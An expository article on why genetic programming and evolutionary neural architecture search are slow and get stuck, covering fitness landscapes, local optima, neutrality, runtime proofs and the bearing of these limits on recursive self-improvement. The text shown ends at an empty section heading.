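# Why genetic programming and evolutionary architecture search are slow and get stuck, and what this implies for recursive self-improvement

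## How evolutionary search finds programs and network designs

Genetic programming (GP) is a method for evolving computer programs. The user supplies a way to score how well a program does a job. The computer generates a population of random programs, then repeatedly keeps those that score best and makes altered copies of them. Neural architecture search (NAS) automates the design of neural networks, including the number and type of layers and how they connect. One branch of NAS evolves network designs as GP evolves programs. Neither method requires anyone to know the form of the answer in advance, but both can use enormous numbers of trials and can stall well short of a good result.

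These weaknesses are relevant to recursive self-improvement (RSI), a process in which a system improves itself and the improved system carries out the next round. An AI system that rewrites its own code is searching among programs, as GP does, so it might have the same limits. Whether it does depends on what causes GP's limits.

The idea of evolving programs is nearly as old as the electronic computer. McDermott and O'Reilly (2012), in *Genetic Programming*, trace it to Alan Turing, who in 1950 compared the search for a machine that can learn to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment replacing natural selection. In 1980 Smith proposed evolving variable-length lists of rules for tasks such as playing poker and finding a way through a maze. Cramer was the first to evolve programs in the form of trees, in 1985, and produced one that multiplied. In 1987 Schmidhuber applied the method to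 the improvement procedure itself. The modern field dates from John Koza's 1992 book, which established the standard form of crossover and a set of test problems. Koza kept random mutation to a minimum in those experiments to make clear that genetic programming was different from random search.

### The loop

GP usually stores a program as a tree. The inner nodes are operations, and the leaves are inputs and constants, which are called terminals. In the tree for x² + 1, the root is a plus sign, with the constant 1 and a multiplication sign below it. The multiplication sign has an x on each of its two branches. Linear GP instead stores a program as a list of instructions that run in order and read and write a few registers. In stack-based GP, each instruction takes its inputs from the top of a stack and puts its result back there.

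*A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) describes the standard procedure. The computer first builds a population of program trees by choosing operations and terminals at random, up to a maximum depth. It then runs every program on a set of test cases and uses a fitness function to turn the difference between actual and desired output into a single score. The fitness function is usually the only description of the problem that the search uses.

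The next step is selection. In the most common version, tournament selection, the computer draws a few programs at random and makes the best of them a parent. Because only rank matters, a program that is far better than its rivals wins no more tournaments than one that is barely better. This keeps a single lucky find from filling the next generation with its children. Mediocre programs still occasionally become parents.

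Parents produce children in two ways. Crossover copies two parents, picks a node at random in each, and replaces the branch below the first node with the branch below the second. Mutation copies one parent, picks a node at random, and replaces the branch there with a new random one. Traditionally, crossover makes about 90% of the children and mutation about 1%, and most of the rest are plain copies. At least half the nodes in a typical tree are leaves, so choosing nodes uniformly would often move only a leaf or a very small branch. Koza therefore suggested choosing inner nodes 90% of the time. The children form the next generation, and the loop repeats until some program is good enough or the budget runs out.

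Crossover and mutation ignore what the code does. They choose at random where to cut and what to insert, and only the selection that follows gives the search direction. The search works this way because programs are discrete, so a plus sign cannot be changed gradually into a multiplication sign. Langdon and Qureshi, in *Genetic Programming*, contrast programs with the weights of a neural network, which vary smoothly, so calculus gives the direction in which to adjust them.

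### A worked example

Poli and colleagues illustrate the loop with a small search for an expression equal to x² + x + 1. The available operations are addition, subtraction, multiplication and a protected division that returns 1 when the divisor is zero, so that every possible tree will run. The terminals are x and random constants. Each candidate's score is its error, measured as the absolute difference from the target summed over 21 points from −1.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. Lower scores are better, and zero is a perfect match.

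A population of four random trees happens to contain x + 1 (error 7.7), x² + 1 (11.0), the constant 2 (17.98) and x (28.7). The second generation then comes about like this:

| Operation | Parents and their errors | Child | Child's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | x + 1 (7.7) | x + 1 | 7.7 |
| Mutation | 2 (17.98) | 1 | 11.0 |
| Crossover | x + 1 (7.7), x (28.7) | x | 28.7 |
| Crossover | x² + 1 (11.0), x + 1 (7.7) | x² + x + 1 | 0 |

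The mutation replaces the leaf 2 in the tree for 2 + 0 with the random branch x ÷ x, which equals 1, and the error falls from 17.98 to 11.0. The successful crossover starts from the tree for 1 + x·x and replaces the first x of the product with the branch x + 1 from the other parent. The result is 1 + (x + 1)·x, which is the target.

The other crossover raises the error from 7.7 in a parent to 28.7 in the child. The errors can also be misleading. The constant 1 and the expression x² + 1 both have an error of 11.0, although only x² + 1 contains the square needed for the answer.

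The example is easier than a typical problem, as Poli and colleagues acknowledge. Each of the two parents in the successful crossover has five nodes, so there are 25 ways to replace a branch of one with a branch of the other, and six of them produce the target exactly. The odds are much lower for larger problems. In practice, populations run to thousands or millions of programs, according to *Example of a Run of Genetic Programming*, which works through the same polynomial.

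### The same loop for network designs

To evolve neural networks, the search needs a description of a network that it can cut up and alter. *Seq103* (2026), a recent system of this kind, follows the usual division of neural architecture search (NAS) into three parts: a space of allowed designs, a strategy for searching it (evolution is one option), and a way of evaluating a design.

*Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (Real, Moore and colleagues, 2017) applies nearly the same loop to network designs. It represents each network as a graph whose edges are mostly convolutions, operations that slide small filters across an image. The population held 1,000 networks, each of which began as a single layer with no convolutions. At each step a computer picked two networks at random and compared their accuracy on images held back from training. It deleted the worse one, copied the better one,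 and applied to the copy one of eleven mutations, which Real and colleagues chose to resemble changes a human designer would try. These included inserting or removing a convolution, adding a connection that skips layers, and changing the learning rate. The computer then trained the copy, measured its accuracy and added it to the population. The best network classified 94.6% of the test images correctly.

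That experiment relied almost entirely on mutation, but crossover can also be applied to networks. *Hyperparameter and Neural Architecture Search via Evolutionary Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents a network as a sequence of genes, each specifying an operation and the source of its input. A child inherits each gene from either parent with equal probability, and mutation replaces genes with random ones at a typical rate of 0.1.

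Evolutionary architecture search differs from GP mainly in how it scores candidates. Evolution chooses only the network's design, and a design has no accuracy until its weights have values, so each candidate must be trained before it can be scored. In the experiment by Real and colleagues, each training run took between a few seconds and a few hours, depending on the size of the network, whereas scoring a candidate in the polynomial example takes only 21 evaluations of a short formula.

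### How many programs there are

The number of possible programs is easy to work out for simple trees. Suppose that every operation takes two inputs. A tree with n operations then has n + 1 leaves, and the number of distinct shapes it can take is the nth Catalan number, (2n)! / ((n + 1)! n!). With p operations to choose from at each inner node and L terminals at each leaf, *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (2019) gives the total as

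Catalan(n) · pⁿ · Lⁿ⁺¹.

The four arithmetic operations and two terminals, x and 1, can form 5,120 trees with three operations. One of them is 1 + (x + 1)·x, so a computer could find the polynomial above by trying every tree. With ten operations there are about 3.6 × 10¹³ trees, which would take over a year to try at a million per second. A program with twenty operations is still very short, but there are about 1.5 × 10²⁸ such trees, and the same computer would need tens of thousands of times the age of the universe to try them all. Each further operation multiplies the total by a factor that approaches 32.

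These figures count trees as written, but many trees compute the same function, as x + 1 and 1 + x do. A large space therefore need not mean that correct programs are rare. Langdon and Poli (1998), in *Boolean Functions Fitness Spaces*, tested this by drawing ten million random trees at each of many lengths, built from the logical operations AND, OR, NAND and NOR. Above a certain minimum length, the share of trees that computed a given function hardly changed as the trees grew, so the number of correct trees rose about as fast as the total number of trees. Langdon and Poli described this as an experimental finding that they had not proved in general.

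The difficulty of a search therefore depends on the fraction of the space that is any good, which can be tiny. One of Langdon and Poli's test problems was six-bit parity, where the task is to decide whether the number of ones among six bits is even. There are 64 possible inputs, and about 90% of the random trees were right on exactly 32 of them, the score expected from guessing. The best tree in the sample was right on 37. Adding exclusive-or to the permitted operations enlarged the space but made the problem easier, and complete solutions began to turn up in random samples.

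### Two yardsticks

Random search draws candidates independently and keeps the best, so if one program in a million solves the problem, the search needs a million draws on average. An evolutionary method that does no better with the same amount of compute gains nothing from deriving new candidates from earlier ones.

In hill climbing, each program inherits from the one before it, but there is no population or crossover. Lissovoi and Oliveto (2018), in *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming*, describe a version simple enough for mathematical proof. It keeps a single tree and makes one small random change at each step: inserting an operation with a new leaf, deleting a leaf or substituting one symbol for another. It keeps the child if its score is no worse than the parent's. *Runtime Analysis of Cartesian Genetic Programming in Evolving Boolean Functions* (2026) studies the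 same acceptance rule for programs represented as graphs. If GP beats random search but only equals hill climbing, then its advantage comes from inheritance, and the population and crossover add nothing.

### Slow and stuck

Any search of this sort obeys a simple identity:

total cost = number of candidates × cost of judging one.

Poli and colleagues break GP's running time down further, into the product of the number of runs, the generations per run, the population size, the average program size and the number of test cases. The first three give the number of candidates, and the last two determine how much computation each one requires. A single run of 50 generations with 500 programs evaluates 25,000 candidates. If the programs average 50 nodes and are tested on 21 cases, the run takes about 26 million elementary operations, perhaps a second on a laptop. If each candidate is instead a network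 that takes an hour to train, the same 25,000 candidates occupy one machine for nearly three years.

Designers of NAS systems therefore work on both factors. *Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search with Dual Contrastive Learning* (2025) caps its search at 100 or 150 real evaluations, depending on the benchmark. A learned predictor estimates the scores in four of every five generations, and in the fifth the system fully trains ten promising designs. The same multiplication applies to self-rewriting AI systems. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) point out that testing M modified agents on N programming tasks takes M × N complete agent runs.

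A search is slow when it needs many trials or when each trial takes a lot of computing time. If each new candidate has probability p of beating the best so far, and evaluating a candidate takes computing time c, then the expected computing time to the next improvement is c/p. The search is stuck when c/p is more computing time than its users could provide.

If p is one in a million and each trial takes a millisecond, the wait is about 17 minutes. If each trial takes an hour, the wait is a million hours, or 114 years on one machine. The 250 computers that Real and colleagues ran in parallel would cut that to five and a half months, which a rich laboratory might tolerate but most researchers could not. Faster hardware can help when a search is merely slow like this. It does very little when p is one in 10¹⁵, and nothing when p is zero, as it is for a hill climber at a local optimum, where no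 single allowed change improves the result. In such cases the remedy has to raise p, through a different score or a different way of making changes.

The value of p also tends to fall as a run goes on, because good programs are much harder to improve than random ones. Poli and colleagues write that practitioners usually stop GP runs after ten to fifty generations, since the most productive search happens early and a run that has not found a solution by then is unlikely to find one in a reasonable time.

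## Local optima, plateaus and valleys in the space of programs

Whether a search can get stuck depends on its scores and on the changes it is allowed to make. Researchers put the two together in a fitness landscape, a picture whose origin Ochoa, Verel and colleagues (2014), in *Local Optima Networks*, trace to the population geneticist Sewall Wright. A landscape has three parts: a set S of candidates, a rule V that gives each candidate x a set of neighbours V(x), and a fitness function f. The neighbours of x are the candidates that a single allowed change can make from it. If high scores are good, x is a local optimum when

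f(y) ≤ f(x) for every neighbour y in V(x), and f(z) > f(x) for some z elsewhere in S.

Suppose the task is exclusive-or, where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs, x and y, is 1. A program scores one point for each of the four possible input pairs it gets right, so the best score is 4. The program x NAND y outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, and it scores 3. If the only allowed change is to replace one operator with another or one variable with the other, this program has five neighbours: x OR y scores 3, x AND y and x NOR y score 1, and x NAND x and y NAND y score 2. None of them beats 3, so x NAND y is a local optimum.

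x NAND y would no longer be a local optimum if a single change could add an operation together with a whole new branch. Its score would be the same, but it would have a better neighbour, (x NAND y) AND (x OR y), which is right on all four inputs.

Mutation in standard GP sometimes picks the root of the tree and replaces the whole program, so any program can in principle turn into any other in one step. By the definition above, such a search has no local optima. But the chance of drawing the right replacement may be so small that the search is still stuck in practice. Studies of program landscapes therefore usually count programs as neighbours only if a small change turns one into the other.

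The way a candidate is written down also affects how many local peaks the landscape has. In a tutorial on the theory of GP, Langdon shows one landscape twice, with its two coordinates stored first in Gray code and then in ordinary binary. Consecutive numbers differ by one bit in Gray code, whereas the step from 3 (011) to 4 (100) in binary changes three bits. The binary version has more local peaks, although every point has the same score in both.

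### Basins, plateaus and valleys

The basin of attraction of a local optimum is the set of starting points from which a hill climber reaches it. An optimum with a small basin is hard to find even if nothing blocks the way up to it.

A plateau is a connected set of candidates with equal scores. Some plateaus include candidates that are one step from a higher score. If the exclusive-or search can also insert one operation with one new input, x NAND y can become (x NAND y) AND x, which still scores 3. A second insertion changes the last x to x OR y, which produces exclusive-or. A hill climber that accepts equal scores can take this route, but it can't use the score to choose among the many equal-scoring first steps.

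A valley separates a program from a better one if every path of single changes between them passes through programs that score worse than the first. A hill climber never enters a valley. Other searches may cross one, but how long they take depends on the valley's depth and width.

These terms describe single programs, but a population can keep improving while its best member is at a local optimum. Suppose a population contains x NAND y, with a score of 3, and (x OR y) AND y, with a score of 2. Crossover can replace the last y of the second program with the first program, which gives a perfect program. A population is stuck only when no member, and no pair of members, has a realistic chance of producing something better. Langdon evolved a quartic polynomial in ten runs with populations of 50, and saw one population trapped at a local optimum by generation 7.

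### The Santa Fe ant

The most thorough map of a program landscape is for a toy problem, in which a program steers an ant around a grid of 32 by 32 squares whose edges wrap round. A twisting trail of 89 food pellets runs across the grid. The program can move the ant forward, turn it left or turn it right. The operation IfFoodAhead runs its first branch if there is food on the square ahead and its second if not. Prog2 runs two branches in order, and Prog3 runs three. The program's score is the number of pellets the ant eats before time runs out.

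In *Why Ants Are Hard* (1998), Langdon and Poli examined 889 million programs to explain why GP did so poorly on this problem. They enumerated the short programs and sampled longer ones at random. The 12 shortest solutions have 11 nodes each and differ only in the directions of their turns and the rotation of the three branches at the root. The permitted symbols can form about 2.55 million programs of that size, so roughly one in 213,000 is a solution.

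For longer programs, the density of solutions can be calculated from the effort of random search. Effort, the usual measure in GP, is the number of programs a method must evaluate for a 99% chance of success. For random search, it is about 4.6 divided by the density of solutions. The efforts Langdon reports imply that about one program in 87,000 is a solution at 18 nodes, one in 260,000 at 25 nodes, one in 590,000 at 50 and one in a million at 500. Solutions are rare at all these lengths, but their density falls only about twelvefold while the length grows nearly thirtyfold.

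The landscape gives a search little guidance towards solutions. Any useful guidance should let a search do far better than chance, and even a density of one in 87,000 is no great obstacle for a computer. Langdon and Poli counted two programs as neighbours if they had the same shape and differed in one symbol. Many programs with middling scores had no better neighbour. The 11-node solutions had no neighbour that scored above 36 out of 89, and most of their neighbours scored below 24, so a hill climber could hardly ever reach them through small improvements. Solutions of up to 14 nodes were almost as isolated, and samples of longer programs showed a similar pattern. The number of neighbours with equal scores also grew in proportion to program length, which created large plateaus. Langdon compares the landscape to karst, limestone country in which deep ravines cut up the plateaus.

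Average scores were also misleading. Programs longer than 18 nodes tended to score higher than 18-node programs, although solutions were more common at 18 nodes. Among short programs, the tree shapes with the highest average scores contained no solutions. This is partly because the wrapped edges and the time limit let an ant collect a lot of food without really following the trail.

The effort of different methods reflects all this:

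| Method | Programs evaluated |
|---|---|
| Random programs of 18 nodes | 400,000 |
| Random programs of 50 nodes | 2,700,000 |
| Random programs of 500 nodes | 4,700,000 |
| Random programs built as GP usually builds its first generation | 15,000,000 |
| Standard GP | 450,000 |
| Hill climbing | 955,000 or 1,671,000 |
| Strict hill climbing | 186,000 or 738,000 |
| Mutation only, with a population and a size limit | 136,000 |

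Where there are two figures, the first is for mutations that replaced a branch with one 50% to 150% as large, and the second is for another way of choosing the new branch's size.

GP did no better than random sampling of programs at the best length. This comparison is a little unfair to GP, since nobody knows the best length in advance. Random sampling of programs with 50 or 500 nodes took six to ten times as much effort as GP. Strict hill climbing, which moves only to programs with better scores, needed less than half GP's effort with one kind of mutation and about 1.6 times GP's effort with the other. On this problem, the kind of mutation mattered more than whether the search used a population.

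Changing the score also helped. When Langdon redefined the task so that the ant had to follow the trail in roughly the right order, a simple GP system did about three times better.

Langdon asks in the tutorial how far an ant on a small grid represents programs that people want, and the answer is not obvious. Langdon and Poli (2002) argue from two benchmark problems that false peaks are one reason such problems appear hard, and that GP researchers had paid too little attention to these peaks.

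### Parity

On parity problems, where a program must tell whether the number of ones among its inputs is even, the score gives the search little guidance. Any program that ignores one of the inputs gets exactly half the cases right, because flipping that input changes the correct answer but not the program's output. A program that correctly computes the parity of five inputs out of six therefore scores no better than one that always gives the same answer.

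Many programs that do use every input score no better. Langdon and Poli found that the scores of random trees on six-bit parity had a standard deviation of 0.34 around 32, half of the 64 possible. If a coin toss decided each answer, as in a random function, the standard deviation would be 4. The scores of random programs therefore vary much less than those of random functions, and high scorers that selection could work on are almost absent.

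Adding exclusive-or to the permitted operations makes parity easier, but when it is the only operation allowed, the search landscape is a large plateau with scattered solutions. A program made only of exclusive-ors depends only on which inputs appear in it an odd number of times. If every input does, the program computes parity, possibly with the answers reversed. Otherwise it scores exactly half. Langdon and Poli (1998), in *Why "Building Blocks" Don't Work on Parity Problems*, call this landscape a needle in a haystack, unsuitable for GP or any other search that works by gradual progress. They also show that for large programs the density of solutions doesn't depend on program size but falls exponentially with the number of inputs. In a long random program each input has about an even chance of appearing an odd number of times, so each extra input roughly halves the density.

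Parity is an artificial task, but electronic circuits can have similar landscapes. *Experimental Results and Analysis*, a study of evolved circuits, reports that the landscapes of small multipliers consist largely of planes of equal scores.

Despite these difficulties, GP can solve parity problems. Poli, Page and Langdon's *Smooth Uniform Crossover, Sub-Machine Code GP and Demes* describes a method for solving very large ones by combining a new form of crossover, a faster way of scoring programs and several interacting subpopulations.

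### What long random programs do

The ant and parity problems both show the levelling-off with program length that Langdon and Poli found in samples of random trees, and Langdon later proved a similar result for linear GP. The proof treats the contents of the computer's memory as a state, so N bits give 2ᴺ possible states. Each instruction maps every state to a state. If a program is a random list of instructions, the next state depends only on the present one and on chance, so the process is a Markov chain. Provided that instructions can lead from any state to any other and that some instruction leaves some state unchanged, the distribution of states approaches a fixed limit as the program gets longer, whatever the starting state. The starting state holds the inputs, so the final state of a long random program tends to depend little on them.

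In one of Langdon's examples, the memory is a single bit, which holds the input at the start and the output at the end. There are four instructions: set the bit to 0, set it to 1, flip it, or do nothing. The first two erase the input for good. The probability that a random program of n instructions contains neither of them is (1/2)ⁿ, so fewer than one in a thousand ten-instruction programs still depends on its input. In the limit of long programs, half always output 0 and half always output 1.

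Real designs avoid the worst of this. Trees read the inputs again at their leaves, and a linear system can prevent programs from overwriting the inputs. In both cases, a fixed share of long programs still computes something of interest. If every instruction is reversible, no information is lost. All reversible functions then become equally likely in a large computer, and scores follow a bell curve, with nearly every program close to the average and an exponentially small share solving the problem. The program length needed to reach the limit ranges from fairly short on some machines to exponentially long in the size of the memory on others.

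The theorem applies only to programs drawn at random. A search that makes small changes to a good program is not sampling from this distribution, and its chance of finding a better one depends on the programs in that program's neighbourhood.

### Mapping the peaks

A landscape with billions of points is too large to inspect directly. A local optima network compresses it into a graph whose nodes are the local optima and whose edges are the routes between them. Ochoa and colleagues build one by running a hill climber from every candidate and recording where it stops. The candidates that lead to the same optimum form its basin. The edge from one optimum to another is weighted by the average probability that a random change to a candidate in the first basin produces a candidate in the second. A version that needs less computation starts from each optimum, makes one or two changes, climbs again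 and records where the climb ends.

Ochoa and colleagues tried this on artificial landscapes made of strings of 18 bits. Each bit's contribution to the score depends on K other bits, so raising K makes the bits interact more. There are only 262,144 such strings, so they could check them all. With K = 2 there were 43 local optima on average, including the best string. With K = 8 there were 1,669, and with K = 17, where every bit affects every other, there were 13,801.

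Higher peaks tended to have larger basins, with a rank correlation above 0.8, which helps a hill climber. But the basin of the best string shrank roughly exponentially as K rose. Fewer than 1% of the points in a typical basin had no neighbour in another basin, yet a random change was still far more likely to stay in its own basin than to reach any particular other one. The expected number of random changes needed to get from a local optimum to the best string, along the shortest route in the network, grew from 21 at K = 2 to 214 at K = 17.

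These landscapes are not made of programs, but they suggest that the number of local optima alone is a poor measure of difficulty, because difficulty also depends on how easily a search can move from one optimum to the next.

### Neutral changes as a way round

The picture of peaks and valleys may exaggerate how trapped a search is. A landscape on a map has only two horizontal dimensions, but a program can change in dozens of ways, and many of those changes leave its score unchanged. A search that accepts these neutral changes might drift along a plateau to a program with a better neighbour, without having to cross a valley.

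Cartesian GP, developed by Julian Miller, allows this drift. It stores a program as a numbered list of gates, each with its operation and the sources of its inputs. The computer starts at the output gate and traces the inputs back. Gates it never reaches have no effect, so mutations can accumulate in them until one further change connects them to the output. In the usual version, a single parent has four mutated children, and a child can replace the parent even if it only matches the parent's score.

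*Finding Needles in Haystacks Is Not Hard with Neutrality* (Yu and Miller, 2002) tested neutrality on four problems and found that it raised the success rate in most cases. On 12-bit parity, the system succeeded in more than 55% of runs of 10,000 iterations, while random sampling failed.

The reply was Collins (2006), in *Finding needles in haystacks is harder with neutrality*. Yu and Miller's parity programs could use only one operation, EQ, which is exclusive-or with the answer reversed. As with exclusive-or alone, nearly every program scores exactly half, so no search can have guidance there. Collins counted the solutions and found that 0.003756% of the possible formulas of up to 100 operations were correct. Each of Yu and Miller's runs tried at most 40,000 programs. The same number of even draws from these formulas would succeed with probability

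1 − (1 − 0.00003756)⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78,

well above the 55% that Yu and Miller reported.

Collins traced the shortfall to the idle gates. In lists of 100 gates, the most common number of active gates was about ten, but 12-bit parity needs at least eleven operations, so many of the programs tried were too short to be correct. Lists of 1,000 gates did noticeably better. A plain random sampler whose programs had no idle parts found 240 solutions in the equivalent of 30 runs, compared with 18 for Collins's best version of Cartesian GP with 100 gates.

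This refutes the parity result, but not the case for neutral drift in general. Parity has no false peaks to get around, and Collins calls it a strange problem for studying neutrality because every change that doesn't find a solution leaves the score the same.

In *A Quantitative Study of Neutrality in GP Boolean Landscapes*, Vanneschi, Pirola and colleagues (2006) tested whether plateaus have exits. They enumerated every program up to a small depth for two-bit parity and mapped the landscape as a graph with one node per plateau. A single change could grow a leaf into a small branch, shrink such a branch back to a leaf, or swap one leaf for another. With exclusive-or and NOT as the operations, 4,164 of the 5,552 programs formed a single plateau at the halfway score, and all 660 solutions lay one change away from it, so drifting among equally scored programs works well there.

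With NAND as the only operation, there were 1,446 programs, eight solutions and 31 plateaus. Nine of these plateaus held programs that got three of the four cases right. In five of the nine, no program had a better neighbour, so a search could drift there for ever. In the other four, more than 60% of the programs had no better neighbour. A sample of larger programs for four-bit parity showed the same tendency. Solutions to that problem were so hard to generate with NAND that Vanneschi and colleagues had to put one into the sample by hand. Neutral changes were also less common on high-scoring plateaus than on low-scoring ones, so a search had less room to drift towards an improvement when it was close to a solution.

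## How long escape takes and how little each trial reveals

A search at a local optimum can still escape if it sometimes makes several changes in one trial. The wait depends mainly on how many changes must happen together. It is easiest to calculate for bit strings, which theorists have studied most. The simplest algorithm keeps one string of n bits. In each trial it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy's score is no worse.

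### The wait at a valley

Suppose the nearest better string differs from the current one in exactly k bits, and a copy with only some of those bits flipped scores worse. A successful trial must flip all k of them and leave the other n − k alone, which has probability

p = (1/n)ᵏ (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The average wait is 1/p trials, which lies between nᵏ and e·nᵏ. For n = 100, it is about 2.7 million trials at k = 3 and 2.6 × 10¹⁰ at k = 5, so each extra bit multiplies the wait by about a hundred. Even at a million trials a second, crossing the five-bit valley takes about seven hours on average.

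On a smooth slope, where every correct bit raises the score, the same algorithm is fast. With i bits still wrong, a trial has a chance of at least i/(e·n) of correcting one of them and changing nothing else. Adding up the waits gives at most

e·n·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n),

which is of order n log n. For 100 bits the total is about 1,400 trials.

Theorists combine the slope and the valley in a test problem called the jump function. The score rises with the number of ones until only k zeros are left, then drops, and is highest when all n bits are one. According to *Runtime Analysis of a Heavy-Tailed (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2020), the standard algorithms that rely on mutation alone need at least order nᵏ trials, however many parents and children they use.

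### Faster ways across

One remedy is to flip more bits. Doerr, Le and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Genetic Algorithms*, proved that the best mutation rate for a valley of width k is about k/n, which cuts the wait from about e·nᵏ to about (e·n/k)ᵏ. Another is to cross two parents whose zeros are in different places. The parents then differ in 2k positions, and a crossover that picks each bit from either parent with equal chance has to pick the one every time, which it does with probability (1/2)²ᵏ = 4⁻ᵏ. For 100 bits, the average waits are:

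| Bits that must change together | Mutation at rate 1/n | Mutation at rate k/n | Crossover of two ideal parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 million | 710,000 | 64 |
| 5 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 4.2 × 10⁸ | 1,024 |
| 8 | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.3 × 10¹² | 65,536 |

Nobody knows k in advance, and a mutation rate that misses k/n by even a small constant factor makes the search slower by an amount exponential in k. Doerr and colleagues therefore draw a new rate for every trial from a heavy-tailed distribution, which produces large values occasionally. They proved that this is slower than using the best rate by only a small power of k. In their experiments with k = 8 and strings of 20 to 150 bits, it was at least 2,000 times faster than the usual rate. A related method, stagnation detection, flips more bits once a search has gone too long without improving. *How the Move Acceptance Hyper-Heuristic Copes With Local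 Optima* (2023) reports that its run times are shorter than those of heavy-tailed mutation by a factor of about √k. *Stagnation Detection Meets Fast Mutation* (2022) combines the two methods, and the combination can be faster than either alone when several better strings lie at the same distance. For a fixed k, the wait with heavy-tailed mutation still grows as nᵏ.

Crossover is limited because a population tends to fill up with near-copies of one string, whose zeros are in the same places. In 2002 Jansen and Wegener gave the first proof that crossover speeds up search on the jump function, but only for an algorithm that used it in at most about one trial in kn. For ordinary crossover rates, theorists could long prove a gain of only about a factor of n. Opris, Lengler and Sudholt came much closer to the ideal in *A Tight O(4ᵏ/p_c) Runtime Bound for a (μ+1) GA on Jumpₖ* (2024), where they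 proved a time of order μn log k + 4ᵏ/p_c for a population of μ strings and crossover probability p_c. Their algorithm makes several children from each pair of parents and considers only the best for the population. The result requires μ to be at least of order kn and p_c to be at most of order 1/k.

In *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms*, Opris and Antipov (2026) instead made the algorithm regularly cross the two most different strings in the population. They proved a time of order k·4ᵏ·n log n, compared with a best known bound of about nᵏ⁻¹ for an algorithm with no special measure to keep its population varied. Crossover helps preserve variety in this algorithm by creating more pairs that are as far apart as the most distant pair so far, whereas theorists had generally believed that it reduces variety or leaves it unchanged.

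The gains can be larger still on problems that suit crossover. *Crossover Can Guarantee Exponential Speed-Ups in Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2023) recounts that Jansen and Wegener constructed functions that a genetic algorithm with crossover solves in order n³ trials, while evolutionary algorithms without it need exponential time. But these proofs don't transfer directly to GP. In a bit string, position 17 means the same thing in both parents, while standard GP crossover moves a branch to a random place in another tree, so it has no comparable way to line up the good parts of two programs. *How the Move Acceptance Hyper-Heuristic Copes With Local Optima* adds that the fastest algorithms for the jump function increasingly look tailored to it.

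Restarting is the simplest remedy. If a run of T trials succeeds with probability q, then repeated fresh runs take at most T/q trials on average. This can turn an infinite expected time into a short one. For example, if half of all runs get stuck forever and the rest finish within T trials, restarts bring the average down to at most 2T. Restarts don't help on the jump function, because the strings with k zeros surround the best string and almost every new run ends among them. In general, the value of a restart depends on the size of the best solution's basin of attraction.

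### Proofs about genetic programming

Most proofs about GP itself concern the one-tree hill climber that Lissovoi and Oliveto describe. The earliest results are for problems where the score depends on how the tree's leaves are arranged, and the tree is never run as a program.

In ORDER, the leaves are x₁ to xₙ and their negations, and the only operation joins two branches. The tree scores a point for each i whose xᵢ appears before its negation when the leaves are read from left to right. This imitates a conditional statement, in which an early test can prevent later code from running. Inserting a missing xᵢ far enough to the left always adds a point, so there are no local optima. If ties go to the smaller tree, the expected time is of order T + n log n, where T is the size of the first tree. For small first trees, that is as fast as the smooth slope.

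In MAJORITY, the tree earns a point for i if xᵢ appears at least once and at least as often as its negation. Suppose a tree has one copy of xᵢ and three of its negation. Inserting another xᵢ brings the tree closer to earning the point but doesn't change the score. A climber that accepts only strict improvements rejects the insertion, and it can stay stuck forever if it makes only one change per trial. If it also accepts equal scores, the wait is at most of order T log T + n log³ n.

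The choice of score can matter just as much. In a third problem, SORTING, the tree's leaves must give the numbers 1 to n in order. Researchers tried five measures of how well sorted a sequence is, keeping the task and the best trees the same. A strict climber that counts the pairs in the right order always finishes in polynomial time, meaning the number of trials grows no faster than some fixed power of n. With each of the other four measures, including the length of the longest ascending run, a climber that makes single changes never finishes if it starts from certain trees.

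Later proofs concern programs with inputs and outputs. The easiest target is a conjunction, which outputs 1 only when all n inputs are 1. If AND is the only operation, a tree that contains k of the n inputs is wrong in 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1 cases. Each new input roughly halves the error, and the climber succeeds in order n log n trials. *Runtime Analysis of Cartesian Genetic Programming in Evolving Boolean Functions* proves that Cartesian GP with D gates needs at most order nD⁵ trials, or nD⁴ if it also accepts neutral changes, which leave the score the same. These upper limits don't prove that neutral changes speed up the search, but experiments in the same paper show a clear speedup.

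Even this easy target becomes hard if the tree may also use negated inputs. A tree that contains both x₁ and its negation always outputs 0. With 20 inputs, 0 is the right answer in all but one of the 1,048,576 cases. The climber almost always ends up with such a contradiction, and the score then hardly helps it find the remaining case. Lissovoi and Oliveto report a proof that the climber then has almost no chance of producing the exact conjunction in polynomial time.

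GP does better when an approximate answer is enough. Doerr, Lissovoi and Oliveto (2023), in *(1+1) Genetic Programming With Functionally Complete Instruction Sets Can Evolve Boolean Conjunctions*, allowed AND, OR and negated inputs, which together can express any Boolean function. The target was the AND of all n inputs. They proved that a simple GP system which scores programs on a modest random sample of inputs very probably finds one whose error rate is below any chosen power of 1/n. This is weaker than it sounds because, for large n, a program that always outputs 0 also meets that bound, with an error rate of only 1/2ⁿ.

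Theory confirms that the search is slow for parity when exclusive-or is the only operation, as the map of the landscape suggested. The expected time is exponential. A correct program must contain every input an odd number of times. When most inputs already meet this condition, a random insertion usually adds another copy of one of them, which makes its count even. The closer the search gets to the solution, the more it therefore tends to drift away.

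Another variant, geometric semantic GP, eliminates local optima. Its mutation keeps the whole parent program and adds code that sets the output for one input combination, so a single change can correct any wrong output. This holds for every target function, including parity. But with n inputs there are 2ⁿ combinations to correct one at a time, which takes order n·2ⁿ trials, or roughly 30 million for 20 inputs. The search therefore becomes impossibly slow as inputs are added. It can fit a limited set of test cases much faster, but Lissovoi and Oliveto found no theory of how well the resulting programs handle other inputs.

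All these proofs leave out a lot, since the standard systems they analyse usually have one program, no crossover and a handful of operations. For programs of the usual tree form, Lissovoi and Oliveto could report results on only two kinds of Boolean function, conjunctions and parity. The theory can show which features of a score or a mutation make a search fast or hopeless, but it can't predict how long a practical GP run will take.

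### ORDER and TRAP in experiments

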